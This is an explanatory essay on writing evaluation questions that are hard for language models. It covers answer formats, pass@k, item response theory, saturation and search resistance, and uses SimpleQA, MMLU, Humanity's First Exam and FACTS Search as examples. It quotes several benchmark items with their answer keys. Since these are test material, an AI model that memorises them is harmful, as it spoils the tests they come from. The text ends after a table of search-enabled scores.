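# How to write evaluation questions that are hard for language models

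## What an evaluation question is and what it is for

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and produces text in reply to what a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers use benchmarks to find out what a model can do and how it compares with others. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and it can have anywhere from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. The result is usually a single number, the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. How well that number measures the model's ability depends on the questions.

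### The parts of a question

"Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is a typical item from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Besides the question text, the item includes an answer key, which is the reference answer used to mark the model's answer (here, Michio Sugeno). It also includes a marking rule, which defines what counts as agreeing with the key, and a decision about which tools the model may use, such as a calculator or a search engine.

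A question must be worded so that it has only one correct answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) gives the example of asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met. "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct, so questions in SimpleQA, the paper's benchmark, had to specify "which city" or "which company". They also had to have answers that don't change over time.

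To check the key, a second writer answered every question without seeing the first writer's answer, and the team dropped any question on which the two disagreed. The team still estimated that about 3% of the remaining questions were flawed. Numerical answers need extra care because a model may give a sensible figure that differs from the key in the last digit. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the same benchmark, therefore includes ranges in its key. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the listed answer is 33.7738, and anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct.

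SimpleQA grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. If a question asks who won an award and the answer is Sugeno, a reply that names Sugeno and a second winner is incorrect. Otherwise a model could get credit by listing every candidate.

The rule must also fix how many tries the model gets. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, 164 small programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. To estimate pass@k they collected n attempts at each problem (n being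 at least k), counted the number c that were correct, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. They then averaged over the problems. If a model gets a question right in 3 attempts out of 10, its pass@1 on that question is 30%, and its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. So a claim that models "fail" a question says little until one knows how many attempts they had. The formula also assumes, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, that the attempts are independent of one another. And a high pass@100 is useful mainly where something can pick the right attempt out of the pile. Programmers can run tests on a hundred programs, but a person with a hundred different names for an award winner is not much better off.

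### Three answer formats

Benchmark writers mostly choose between multiple choice, a short exact answer and a long answer marked against a rubric. These formats differ in how much a model can gain by lucky guessing and in how much work the marking takes.

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, since a simple program can compare one letter with another, but it is also the easiest to guess. Blind guessing scores 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Given five independent tries at a four-option question, a model that guesses blindly will pick the right letter at least once about 76% of the time. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) used four options for MMLU, which became one of the best-known benchmarks, because they wanted something simple to mark and free text had no standard measure.

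A model can beat random guessing on a multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option on MMLU from the options alone (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*). It scored 39%. The same method scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a later version with ten options, where random guessing should score 10%. Apparently the extra wrong options, many of them written by a language model, were easy to tell from the right one.

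A question with a short exact answer requires the model to produce a name, date or number by itself. The chance of a lucky guess is close to zero for a person's name and rather higher for a small whole number. Marking takes more work than with multiple choice, because "Sugeno", "Michio Sugeno" and "Professor M. Sugeno of Japan" are all correct, but an exact text match would reject two of them. The human markers whom Chandak and colleagues used spent more than a minute on each response. A second language model can instead be given the correct answer and asked whether the response matches it. Chandak and colleagues found that even small recent models did this almost as consistently as two humans agree with each other. Testing 17 models this way cost no more than testing them by multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider. When strong models judged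 responses without seeing the correct answer, they passed many wrong ones. The format also needs questions with a single right answer, and more than half of the multiple-choice questions that the team examined did not meet this condition once the options were removed.

Some questions have answers with no single correct wording, such as a diagnosis with reasons or a description of a picture. For these, the writer supplies a rubric, a list of points that are marked separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factual tests from Google, includes a question that shows a photograph of a locomotive and asks what it is and when it was introduced. The rubric's two essential facts are that the engine is number 2203 of the Sonora–Baja California railway and that its year is 1949. One model identified the engine but gave the wrong year, so it covered half of the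 essential facts. It also failed a second check, for statements that contradict the rubric. A long answer full of plausible statements may match several points of a rubric by luck, though not all of them, and the second check penalizes the statements that contradict it.

Marking by rubric costs the most because someone has to write a rubric for each question, and a person or model has to check every answer against it point by point. It is less clear than it used to be which of these steps accounts for the cost. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had cheap models mark answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, and differences between the markers only 0.2%. Removing the rubric's detailed criteria while keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. If that holds generally, the money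 should go into the reference answer and hardly any into the marker. But those percentages measure how far models agree with each other. When Cheng and colleagues compared their automatic marker with people, agreement was weaker, at 72 out of 100 for covering the essential facts and 78 for spotting contradictions. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, attribute some of the problems with rubrics to ambiguous wording and propose writing them as short computer programs instead.

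### With and without search

The question about the Rosenblatt award, with the same wording and answer key, can test either a model's memory or its ability to look something up. In closed-book testing, the model gets only the question and must recall Michio Sugeno's name from its training. In search-enabled testing, the model may search and read the web while answering, so it can search for the award, open a list of past winners and copy out the name for 2010.

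GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, answered 38% of SimpleQA correctly in closed-book testing, and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered 9%. In OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025), versions of the two models with web search scored 90% and 88%. Search raised both scores and shrank the gap between them from about 30 points to 2. With search, SimpleQA had lost nearly all its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with the test-taker's ability. Haas and colleagues found the same with their cleaned-up version, on which the best model scored 55% from memory and models with tools were nearly perfect. They recommend it for closed-book use only.

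A good closed-book score is a poor guide to performance with search. Cheng and colleagues gave 15 models one closed-book test and one test with search. GPT-4.1 beat Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 52% to 29% on the closed-book test but lost to it by 65% to 75% on the test with search. The two tests used different questions, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of search. Anyone who calls a question hard needs to say whether the model could use search.

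### Saturation

When Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in 2020, it was a very hard test, and they expected it to last. It had 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students had collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for graduate and medical exams. Most models scored about 25%, the same as guessing. The best version of GPT-3 got 43.9%, and people without special training, recruited online, got 34.5%. The team estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, based partly on the results of real exam-takers and partly on what they called an educated guess.

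MMLU lasted about four years. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a harder replacement, noted that several leading models had passed 90% by early 2025. By August 2026 the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 gave no MMLU score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records the omission and cautions that developers can have other reasons for leaving out a score, including cost and marketing, but in this case the scores had stopped being informative anyway.

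A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores bunch together far below that ceiling, the benchmark is merely stagnant, and better models may spread them out again. To measure the bunching, the paper divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. On a test of 10,000 questions, scores of 92% for the best model and 90% for the fifth-best give an index of 0.78, which the paper classes as high. If the fifth-best model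 scores 80% instead, the index is almost zero.

Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, but that count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The study uses the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. This overstates how much of a gap between scores could be due to chance. By the ordinary formula, a gap of two points on 10,000 questions is nearly five standard errors, which is too large to be chance. When the study used the full number of questions instead, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation class. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of saturated benchmarks.

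Saturation can be good news, because if the questions were sound, the models have learned to do the task. But the benchmark is then useless for comparing them, and someone has to write another. Changing the format helps for a while. Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from suitable questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and scores fell by more than 20 points. Format seems to matter little in the longer run, since Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between open-ended tests and multiple-choice or similar ones. Larger tests were less saturated, as were tests assembled by experts, though the age of the benchmarks makes the second comparison harder to interpret. More questions make it possible to detect smaller differences between models, but only if the models still get some of them wrong, which is why there is demand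 for harder questions.

### Who writes the questions and who uses the scores

Students collected the questions in MMLU for an academic project. OpenAI's own AI trainers, who write and check material for its models, produced SimpleQA. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, gathered the questions for Humanity's Last Exam from nearly 1,000 specialists, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

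Laboratories that sell language models also write benchmarks to test them. Google researchers made both SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS tests, and a Google model had the highest score on each benchmark when it was released. This is a good reason to want outsiders to run the tests too, though it is not evidence of cheating. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs such tests, warns that two scores on the same benchmark are often hard to compare. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, changing only the software through which GPT-5 worked changed its score by up to 11%.

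Companies still use benchmark scores to decide which model to deploy and to advertise their own models. According to Akhtar and colleagues, the scores also inform investment and public policy. A saturated benchmark can mislead all of these users, because a half-point lead appears to rank one model above another but may be noise.

An obscure question can still be easy. The Rosenblatt question is extremely obscure, but a search engine answers it immediately. Better sources of difficulty are expertise, where the answer requires specialist knowledge; synthesis, where the model must combine facts from several documents; buried facts, where the answer is somewhere in a large amount of text; and long analysis, where the model must get many steps right in a row. All four work only if the question is search-resistant, meaning that a person or model without expertise cannot get the answer with a few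 ordinary searches.

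## Why a question must separate strong models from weak ones

A question that every model answers correctly, or that every model gets wrong, doesn't help anyone decide which model is better. Removing it from a benchmark leaves the ranking unchanged. A question writer therefore needs both difficulty, meaning how few of the models tested answer correctly, and discrimination, meaning how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. A question can be difficult without discriminating at all. For example, a model asked which card someone has just drawn from a shuffled pack will be wrong 51 times out of 52, however capable it is.

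People who design exams for humans have measured both properties for decades. Their methods carry over easily to language models because they require only a table of which models got which questions right.

### The share correct and the discrimination index

Classical test theory, the older method, gives each question two numbers, the share correct and the discrimination index. The share correct is the fraction of the models trying the question that answered it correctly. Testers often call this the difficulty index, although a higher value means an easier question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines the discrimination index as the correlation, across models, between the mark on the question (1 or 0) and the total on all the other questions. The index is high if the models that get the question right also do well on the others, about zero if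 there is no connection, and negative if weaker models do better on the question.

Suppose six models score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on the rest of a test. Only the three best models answer question A correctly, and only the models with 10, 30 and 60 points answer question B correctly. Half the models get each question right, so the questions are equally difficult. But A has an index of 0.88 and B an index of −0.10, so ranking the models by question B would be almost random.

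*EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of 871 art history questions, counts an index of 0.30 or more as good and anything under 0.10 as poor. Its questions averaged 0.514. The true/false questions had an index of only 0.245, probably because guessing alone gets half of them right.

A subject can be difficult and still do little to separate strong models from weak ones. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) estimated difficulty and discrimination for the subjects in MMLU. High-school government and politics and high-school psychology had some of the highest average discrimination. College mathematics, abstract algebra and high-school mathematics had the lowest, although they were relatively difficult. One plausible reason is that many of the models were guessing on the mathematics questions, and a lucky guess doesn't depend on ability.

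A weakness of classical test theory is that its statistics depend on both the question and the test-takers. A question that 40% of models answered correctly in 2023 might be answered correctly by 95% today, even with the same wording. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports figures for MMLU from 66 models that predate November 2023, and for the harder MMLU-Pro from 72 models released after June 2024. It warns against comparing the two tests' difficulty figures because different models took them.

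### Item response theory

Item response theory ("item" is the testers' word for a question) gets round this by giving models and questions separate numbers on a common scale. A widely used version has two numbers per question:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a particular model answers a particular question correctly. θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, θ − b is zero and P is 50%. With a = 1, a model one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance and a model two units above it has an 88% chance. With a = 2, the curve is twice as steep, and a model only one unit above has an 88% chance. The scale has no natural zero, so researchers usually put the average tested model near 0 and make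 one unit equal to one standard deviation.

Nobody observes θ, a or b directly, so a program estimates them by searching for the values that make the table of right and wrong answers most probable. Giving every question its own a is worth the added complexity. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the model to eight safety benchmarks and found that a varied about tenfold within each. A simpler version with one a for all questions fitted significantly worse on all eight.

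The formula also shows how much a single answer is worth. The information in a question, for a model of ability θ, is

I = a²P(1 − P),

with the same a and P as before. Information adds up over questions, and one divided by the square root of the total is roughly the standard error of the ability estimate. P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50%, where it equals one quarter, and it shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0% or 100%. That matches common sense, since one learns little from an answer one could have predicted.

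### How many questions it takes to tell two models apart

Take two models with abilities 2 and 3, and questions with a = 1. On questions with b = −3 the weaker model scores 99.3% and the stronger one 99.8%. The difference is real but tiny, and a short test will bury it in chance. With n questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is the square root of [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)]/n, where P₁ and P₂ are the models' chances of a correct answer. Requiring the difference to be two standard errors gives

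n = 4[P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₂ − P₁)².

For the easy questions, n is about 2,050. For questions with b = 2.5, halfway between the two models' abilities, the models score 38% and 62%, and about 31 questions are enough.

| Question difficulty b | Model with θ = 2 | Model with θ = 3 | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 99.3% | 99.8% | about 2,050 |
| 0 | 88.1% | 95.3% | about 117 |
| 2.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | about 31 |
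| 5 | 4.7% | 11.9% | about 117 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.7% | about 2,050 |

The table is symmetric, so questions that almost no model can answer separate strong models from weak ones just as poorly as questions that almost every model can answer. Someone who reacts to a saturated benchmark by writing the hardest possible questions can easily move from the first row to the last without separating the models any better.

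Multiple choice makes the impossible questions much worse at separating the two models. If there are four options and a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, both models score about 25% on the questions with b = 8. Their scores differ by about a third of a percentage point, and lucky guesses add a lot of noise, so it takes about 150,000 of these questions to tell the models apart. Guessing raises the number of easy questions needed to only about 2,700.

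Questions that no current model can answer may become useful as models improve. A question with b = 8 will be useful once models of ability 7 exist, whereas one with b = −3 is already too easy and will stay so. But including impossible questions is a gamble, because you can't tell from the results alone whether a question is slightly too hard, hopelessly hard, or has a wrong answer key. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fitted model assigns effectively the same maximum difficulty to every question that no tested language model has solved.

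The number of questions needed also depends on discrimination, a. At b = 2.5, raising a from 1 to 2 cuts the number from 31 to about 7, and lowering it to 0.5 raises the number to about 127. But a steeper curve helps only where the question's difficulty is close to the model's ability. For a model of ability 2.5, a question with b = −3 gives about one-sixtieth as much information at a = 2 as at a = 1, because the steeper curve is flatter that far from its middle.

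### What researchers found in real benchmarks

*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) brought the argument to language research, noting that questions every system passes or every system fails are uninformative. In 2021 Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, fitted item response models to the results of 161 systems on 11,873 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. They tried to recover the full ranking of systems from a small sample of the questions. Choosing the questions with the highest discrimination worked better than choosing at random, but choosing the hardest questions worked worse, which suggests that making a benchmark harder is not enough. They also read sixty questions by hand and found that those with negative discrimination were much more often flawed or wrong.

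Rodriguez and colleagues imagine a test with a third of its questions at difficulties between 0 and 1, a third between 2 and 3, and a third between 6 and 7. If the best existing model has ability 4, the test can't reliably show that a new model with ability 5 is better, because it has no questions between 3 and 6. A benchmark therefore needs a spread of difficulties as well as a suitable average. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports that GPQA Diamond's questions are easier and closer together in difficulty than those of a word-guessing contest in the same analysis, so GPQA Diamond may go from hard to saturated quickly.

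How many questions in existing benchmarks are dead weight? The recent counts are lower than one might expect:

- Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice questions. They dropped 8% because every text-generating model gave the same answer, usually the right one. Of the questions that remained after this and a smaller clean-up, 15% had a correlation of 0.2 or less with performance on the rest of their test.
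- In *EduArt*, all the models answered 40 of the 871 questions correctly and another 59 had poor discrimination, which makes 11% altogether.
- Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed only 188 of their 5,255 questions, under 4%, for having no usable answers or no variation across models.

These counts make the benchmarks look better than they are, because one bad model is enough to make a question show some variation, and these studies include plenty of weak models. The models in Land and Bikel's study range from one with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, up to the best commercial systems. A question that only the tiny models get wrong counts as informative in that study, but it doesn't help someone choose between the two best models.

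Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, studied this narrower problem using 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. On their scale, the hardest questions rarely exceeded a difficulty of 1.0, while the top models had abilities well above 3.0. They ranked the strong models by score and compared the result with a ranking based on human votes, using a measure of agreement on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.24 for all the questions together and 0.90 for the 1,000 questions with the most information. It was only 0.38 for the 1,000 questions with the highest discrimination, and the strong models' scores on them had no spread, because those questions had their steep curves at ability levels well below those of the strong models. The study used only twelve models, four of them deliberately weak, which is little data for estimating the properties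 of a single question, so I would trust the direction of the result more than the 0.90.

The remedy that follows from the formula is to choose different questions for each model. Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and b from the results of 102 models, then tested other models one question at a time, always picking the most informative question for the model's current estimated ability. A model that answers correctly gets a harder question next. On MMLU this gave steadier and more valid results than random sampling did with fifty times as many questions. It also selected fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 per 100-question session, against 0.75 with random sampling. The experiments followed six models during their training, so they don't show how well the method ranks finished frontier models.

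All of this assumes that ability is a single number, so in the formula a model with a higher θ has a better chance on every question, whatever the subject. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that two models with similar totals can be good at different groups of questions. A sound question may therefore have a low discrimination index because it tests a skill that the rest of the benchmark barely covers, so a low index is a reason to reread the question before deleting it.

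### The high-school-student rule

One rule of thumb for question writers is that a question is too easy if a high-school student with a web search could answer it. If the answer is on a page anyone can find, every model that can search will find it too, which lowers b in the formula for all of them. If b drops from 2.5 to −3, it takes about 2,050 such questions instead of 31 to distinguish the two models in the example, even though the gap in their abilities hasn't changed.

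Something similar happened to SimpleQA when search nearly closed the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Search must have reduced the benchmark's discrimination as well as its difficulty. If we treat the benchmark as one average question, a drop in difficulty (b) large enough to raise the smaller model from 9% to 88% should have raised the larger one from 38% to about 98%, but it reached only 90%. Discrimination presumably fell because both models were now getting most of their answers from much the same search engine.

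Search can help even on questions written to resist it. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. Gatti, one of the exam's authors, told Tech Brew (2025) that this wasn't totally unexpected, given the tool's access to the internet.

The rule applies to search-enabled testing. In closed-book testing, SimpleQA separated the same two models well, even though a student could look up most of its answers. Passing the rule also doesn't make a question hard. Untrained people did poorly on MMLU, but models still saturated it.

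The rule can also reject questions that are hard for models, because a student is not always a good stand-in for a weak model. In 2015 the rule would have been nearly backwards. *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People and Hard for Computers* (Davis, 2015) proposed testing computers with questions at the level of a fourth-grader or a high-school student, about topics such as time, causality and the human body. SimpleBench later took the same approach, with just over 200 multiple-choice questions that need only high-school knowledge and include spatial puzzles, social situations and trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7%, ahead of every model tested. But the best model, Claude Fable, reached 81.9%, and with so few questions and people, a gap of 1.8 points could easily be chance.

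### Easy questions as a test of reliability

A newer benchmark is a better argument against the rule. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary questions, many of them about pictures. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity's First Exam* that benchmarks concentrate on the hardest thing a model can do and so miss how often it fails at simple things.

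The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the main measure, family pass⁴, gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts. By contrast, pass@k gives credit for a single success. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient version of the family measure. On family pass⁴ they averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

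Random errors alone would cause some of that drop. A model that makes random errors on 3% of its answers will get all four variants right 89% of the time in one pass, 78% in both of two passes and 61% in all of four. The actual average is higher than random errors would produce, so the mistakes seem to cluster on particular questions, which a model can answer but not reliably.

Elementary questions, then, do separate strong models. With 136 families, the gap between 80.5% and 92.4% is nearly three standard errors. Strict scoring isn't the reason, because it can't create information. If models get credit on the earlier easy questions (b = −3) only for sixteen correct answers in a row, their scores of 99.3% and 99.8% become 90% and 96%. The difference looks much clearer, but separating the models by two standard errors still takes about 130 groups of sixteen, or about 2,080 answers, no fewer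 than before.

The choice of questions matters more. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. A question that all five models answered with 99.3% reliability would still have had about a one in eight chance of being kept. The questions are easy for people, but their b for models is well above −3, at least for some models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The high-school-student rule fails here because it uses difficulty for people to predict difficulty for models, and the two differ greatly when the task is counting mugs in a photograph.

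The exam measures something useful, because a model that gets each step right 97% of the time has less than an even chance of finishing a 23-step task without a mistake, which matters a great deal if it is working unsupervised. But the exam can hardly measure the limit of ability. The five best models all score 100% on the lenient measure, so a model that could prove a new theorem might tie with one that couldn't. Easy questions also become less useful over time. Google DeepMind is keeping 432 of the 544 questions private, and until December 15 it is running a public competition, with $50,000 worth of merchandise as prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

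## Resistance to simple search

A non-expert, human or model, should not be able to answer a search-resistant question with a few ordinary searches. This definition leaves open how many searches count as a few and whether the searcher gets five minutes or an afternoon. Question writers use at least four different standards, and they don't always say which one they mean.

### Four standards

Roughly from weakest to strictest, the standards are:

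- First page: the answer doesn't appear on the first page of results when someone searches for the question.
- Single page: no page anywhere states the answer outright.
- Outsider: a capable person from another field fails, even with the web and plenty of time.
- Model: a search-enabled model fails.

One question in FACTS Search, the part of Google's FACTS tests in which models may search, meets the first-page standard but fails the single-page one. It asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted orphan drug designation, a status for treatments of rare diseases, to a drug identified only by its number in the DrugBank database, DB11978. Searching for the question's full text probably brings up general pages about DrugBank and orphan drugs. But once the searcher has the drug's name, one page gives the month (October). Cheng and colleagues made questions of this kind from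 Wikipedia abstracts by replacing the subject's name with a description.

Another of their questions asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers who fought at the 1960 Olympics. It identifies one by an opponent he beat, one by his weight class and one by the two Games he attended. The answer, 5821, presumably doesn't appear on any page. The question still fails the outsider standard, because a patient teenager with no interest in boxing could find the three years and add them up.

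Some questions are too hard for outsiders but not for models. One example is finding the dimension of the irreducible representation of SU(5), a symmetry group used in particle physics, with Dynkin labels (7, 3, 0, 11). The answer, 5,746,000, comes from a textbook formula. A good biologist would have to look up almost every word in the question and might well give up after half an hour. With a whole weekend, the biologist might find the formula and then need only arithmetic, so testing whether outsiders can answer a question means little without a time limit. A current model should manage the calculation without searching.

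Questions that people struggle to answer with a search engine can be easier for a model. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Korea for models that browse the web, reports a trial in which four native Korean speakers tried 60 of its questions. They could use any ordinary search engine but no AI, and they had 30 minutes and one attempt per question. They answered nine correctly (15%) and ran out of time on 44 without reaching an answer. GPT-5.5 answered 26 of the same 60 correctly.

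Half of the sample came from the benchmark's verified questions. On those 30 questions, people got one right and GPT-5.5 got 15, so the model correctly answered at least 14 that a person missed. But only one person tried each question, and a second person might have done better.

The other 30 were synthetic questions "optimized for model failure". People got eight right, nearly as many as GPT-5.5, which got 11. Selecting questions that models fail doesn't necessarily produce questions that people fail. The boxing question is an extreme case. It once met the model standard, because it survived a filter against a Gemini model with search, but it never met the outsider standard. The order of strictness is therefore only a tendency. The model standard also goes out of date with each new model, while outsiders with a search engine improve slowly, if at all.

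### How "Google-proof" changed its meaning

Question writers often call a search-resistant question "Google-proof", a term from a 2011 proposal by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who used it in a quite different sense.

Levesque wanted to test machines with Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two and contain an ambiguous pronoun. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz give the original example in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators.

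Levesque set three conditions for a Winograd schema. People should find it easy, ideally so easy that they don't notice the ambiguity. Simple techniques, such as rules about which nouns can go with which verbs, should not solve it. It should also be Google-proof, which *The Winograd Schema Challenge* defines as there being "no obvious statistical test over text corpora" that reliably picks the right reading.

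A Winograd schema is Google-proof if a program can't answer it by counting how often words occur together on the web. The worry was that word frequencies would reveal the answer, not that somebody had published it. For example, in "The lorry overtook the tractor because it was going so fast," a program that understands nothing about overtaking could choose the lorry by comparing how often "fast lorry" and "fast tractor" occur, so this schema isn't Google-proof. *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* contains 114 schemas and describes checking doubtful ones by comparing Google's counts of result pages.

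Schemas that can't be solved by counting turned out to be difficult to write. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) noted in *WINOGRANDE* that even sets that experts had written carefully contained biases that statistical methods could exploit.

The current meaning of "Google-proof" is close to the outsider standard. The best-known example is GPQA, which has the term in its name. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, skilled non-experts with web access scored 34% on GPQA's 198 hardest questions, while PhD-level experts scored 65%. The term's meaning has nearly reversed since Levesque, whose questions had to be easy for people who didn't search, because GPQA's had to be hard even with unrestricted search. Both sets of writers were trying to prevent shortcuts, meaning ways to reach the correct answer without doing the work the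 question was meant to require.

Instructions to question writers now tend to mix the standards. *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, the Center for AI Safety's 2024 call for questions, required questions to be difficult for non-experts and "not easily answerable via a quick online search". It also required that the questions and answers not be publicly available. These requirements combine a mild outsider standard with the first-page and single-page standards, and they don't define "quick".

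### FACTS Search

FACTS Search, which Google released in December 2025, is a useful case because its questions went through several different filters. It has 1,884 questions (890 public and 994 private) in four sets.

The most reliable way to make a model search is to ask about something that wasn't in its training data. Cheng and colleagues decided against this because models have different training data and cutoff dates. They relied instead on obscure subjects and questions with more than one step.

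| Set | Questions | How the questions were made | Filter against a model with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote them | Gemini 1.5 |
| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | Wikipedia facts, with the subject's name replaced by a description | None |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini combined facts from several Wikipedia articles | A Gemini model |
| KG Hops | 356 | Chained queries in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts | None reported |

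The writers of the Hard Tail set had instructions to ask for information that is hard to extract with a web search. Either no single search should bring up the answer on the first page, or the information should not be readily available word for word online. Meeting either condition was enough. Writers also had to check that Gemini 1.5, the public Gemini model at the time, could not solve the question even with search. One question asks how many solo studio albums the person with the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 had released before reaching that position. The answer is two.

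Three people then used Google to check every question in all four sets. They judged whether the answer was correct, whether any other answer would also be correct, and whether the answer was likely to change within five years. The team kept only the questions that all three people approved on every point. Finally, it removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, could answer without search.

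Every question had to be too hard for a model without search, but only the 596 questions in Hard Tail and Wiki Multi-Doc, just under a third of the total, had to be too hard for a model with search.

The paper compares scores with and without search only for Wiki Two-Hop, which is one part of the benchmark. Gemini models available when the team was building it scored 30% without search and 38% with it, apparently before the final filter was applied. A gain of only eight points suggests that those models had trouble using a search engine for two-step questions. There is no score without search for the full benchmark, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's would be close to zero because the team removed every question that model answered correctly from memory.

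With search on, scores on all 1,884 questions range from 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 83.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5 second at 77.7%. Flash ranks last among the 15 models partly because the filter removed the questions it could answer without searching. The paper gives two scores for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 74.5% in the summary and 69.8% in the detailed results, so small gaps in the middle of the ranking deserve little weight.

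Gemini 3 Pro made an average of 3.4 searches per question, and every model averaged fewer than five. By the definition at the start of this section, most of FACTS Search was no longer search-resistant for the best model when the results came out, even though Gemini 1.5 had failed all of Hard Tail. But the benchmark still separated the models well, with 24 points between the best and worst scores and margins of error of about two points. Questions that can be answered with a few searches can still be useful, provided that some models search badly.

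### What search does to simple questions

SimpleQA is much less resistant to simple search. Most of its questions fail even the first-page standard, which is how GPT-4o mini reached 88% with search. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, scored 63% without search, according to *OpenAI pushes AI agent capabilities with new developer API* (2025). Access to search therefore helped more than the larger model's extra knowledge.

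Later in 2025, models small enough to run on a phone or laptop got similar results. The figures below, for models with search tools, come from *Jan-nano Technical Report* (2025) and *Lucy* (2025).

| Model | Parameters | SimpleQA with search |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy | 1.7 billion | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 59.2% |
| Jan-nano-128k | 4 billion | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek | 671 billion | 78.2% |

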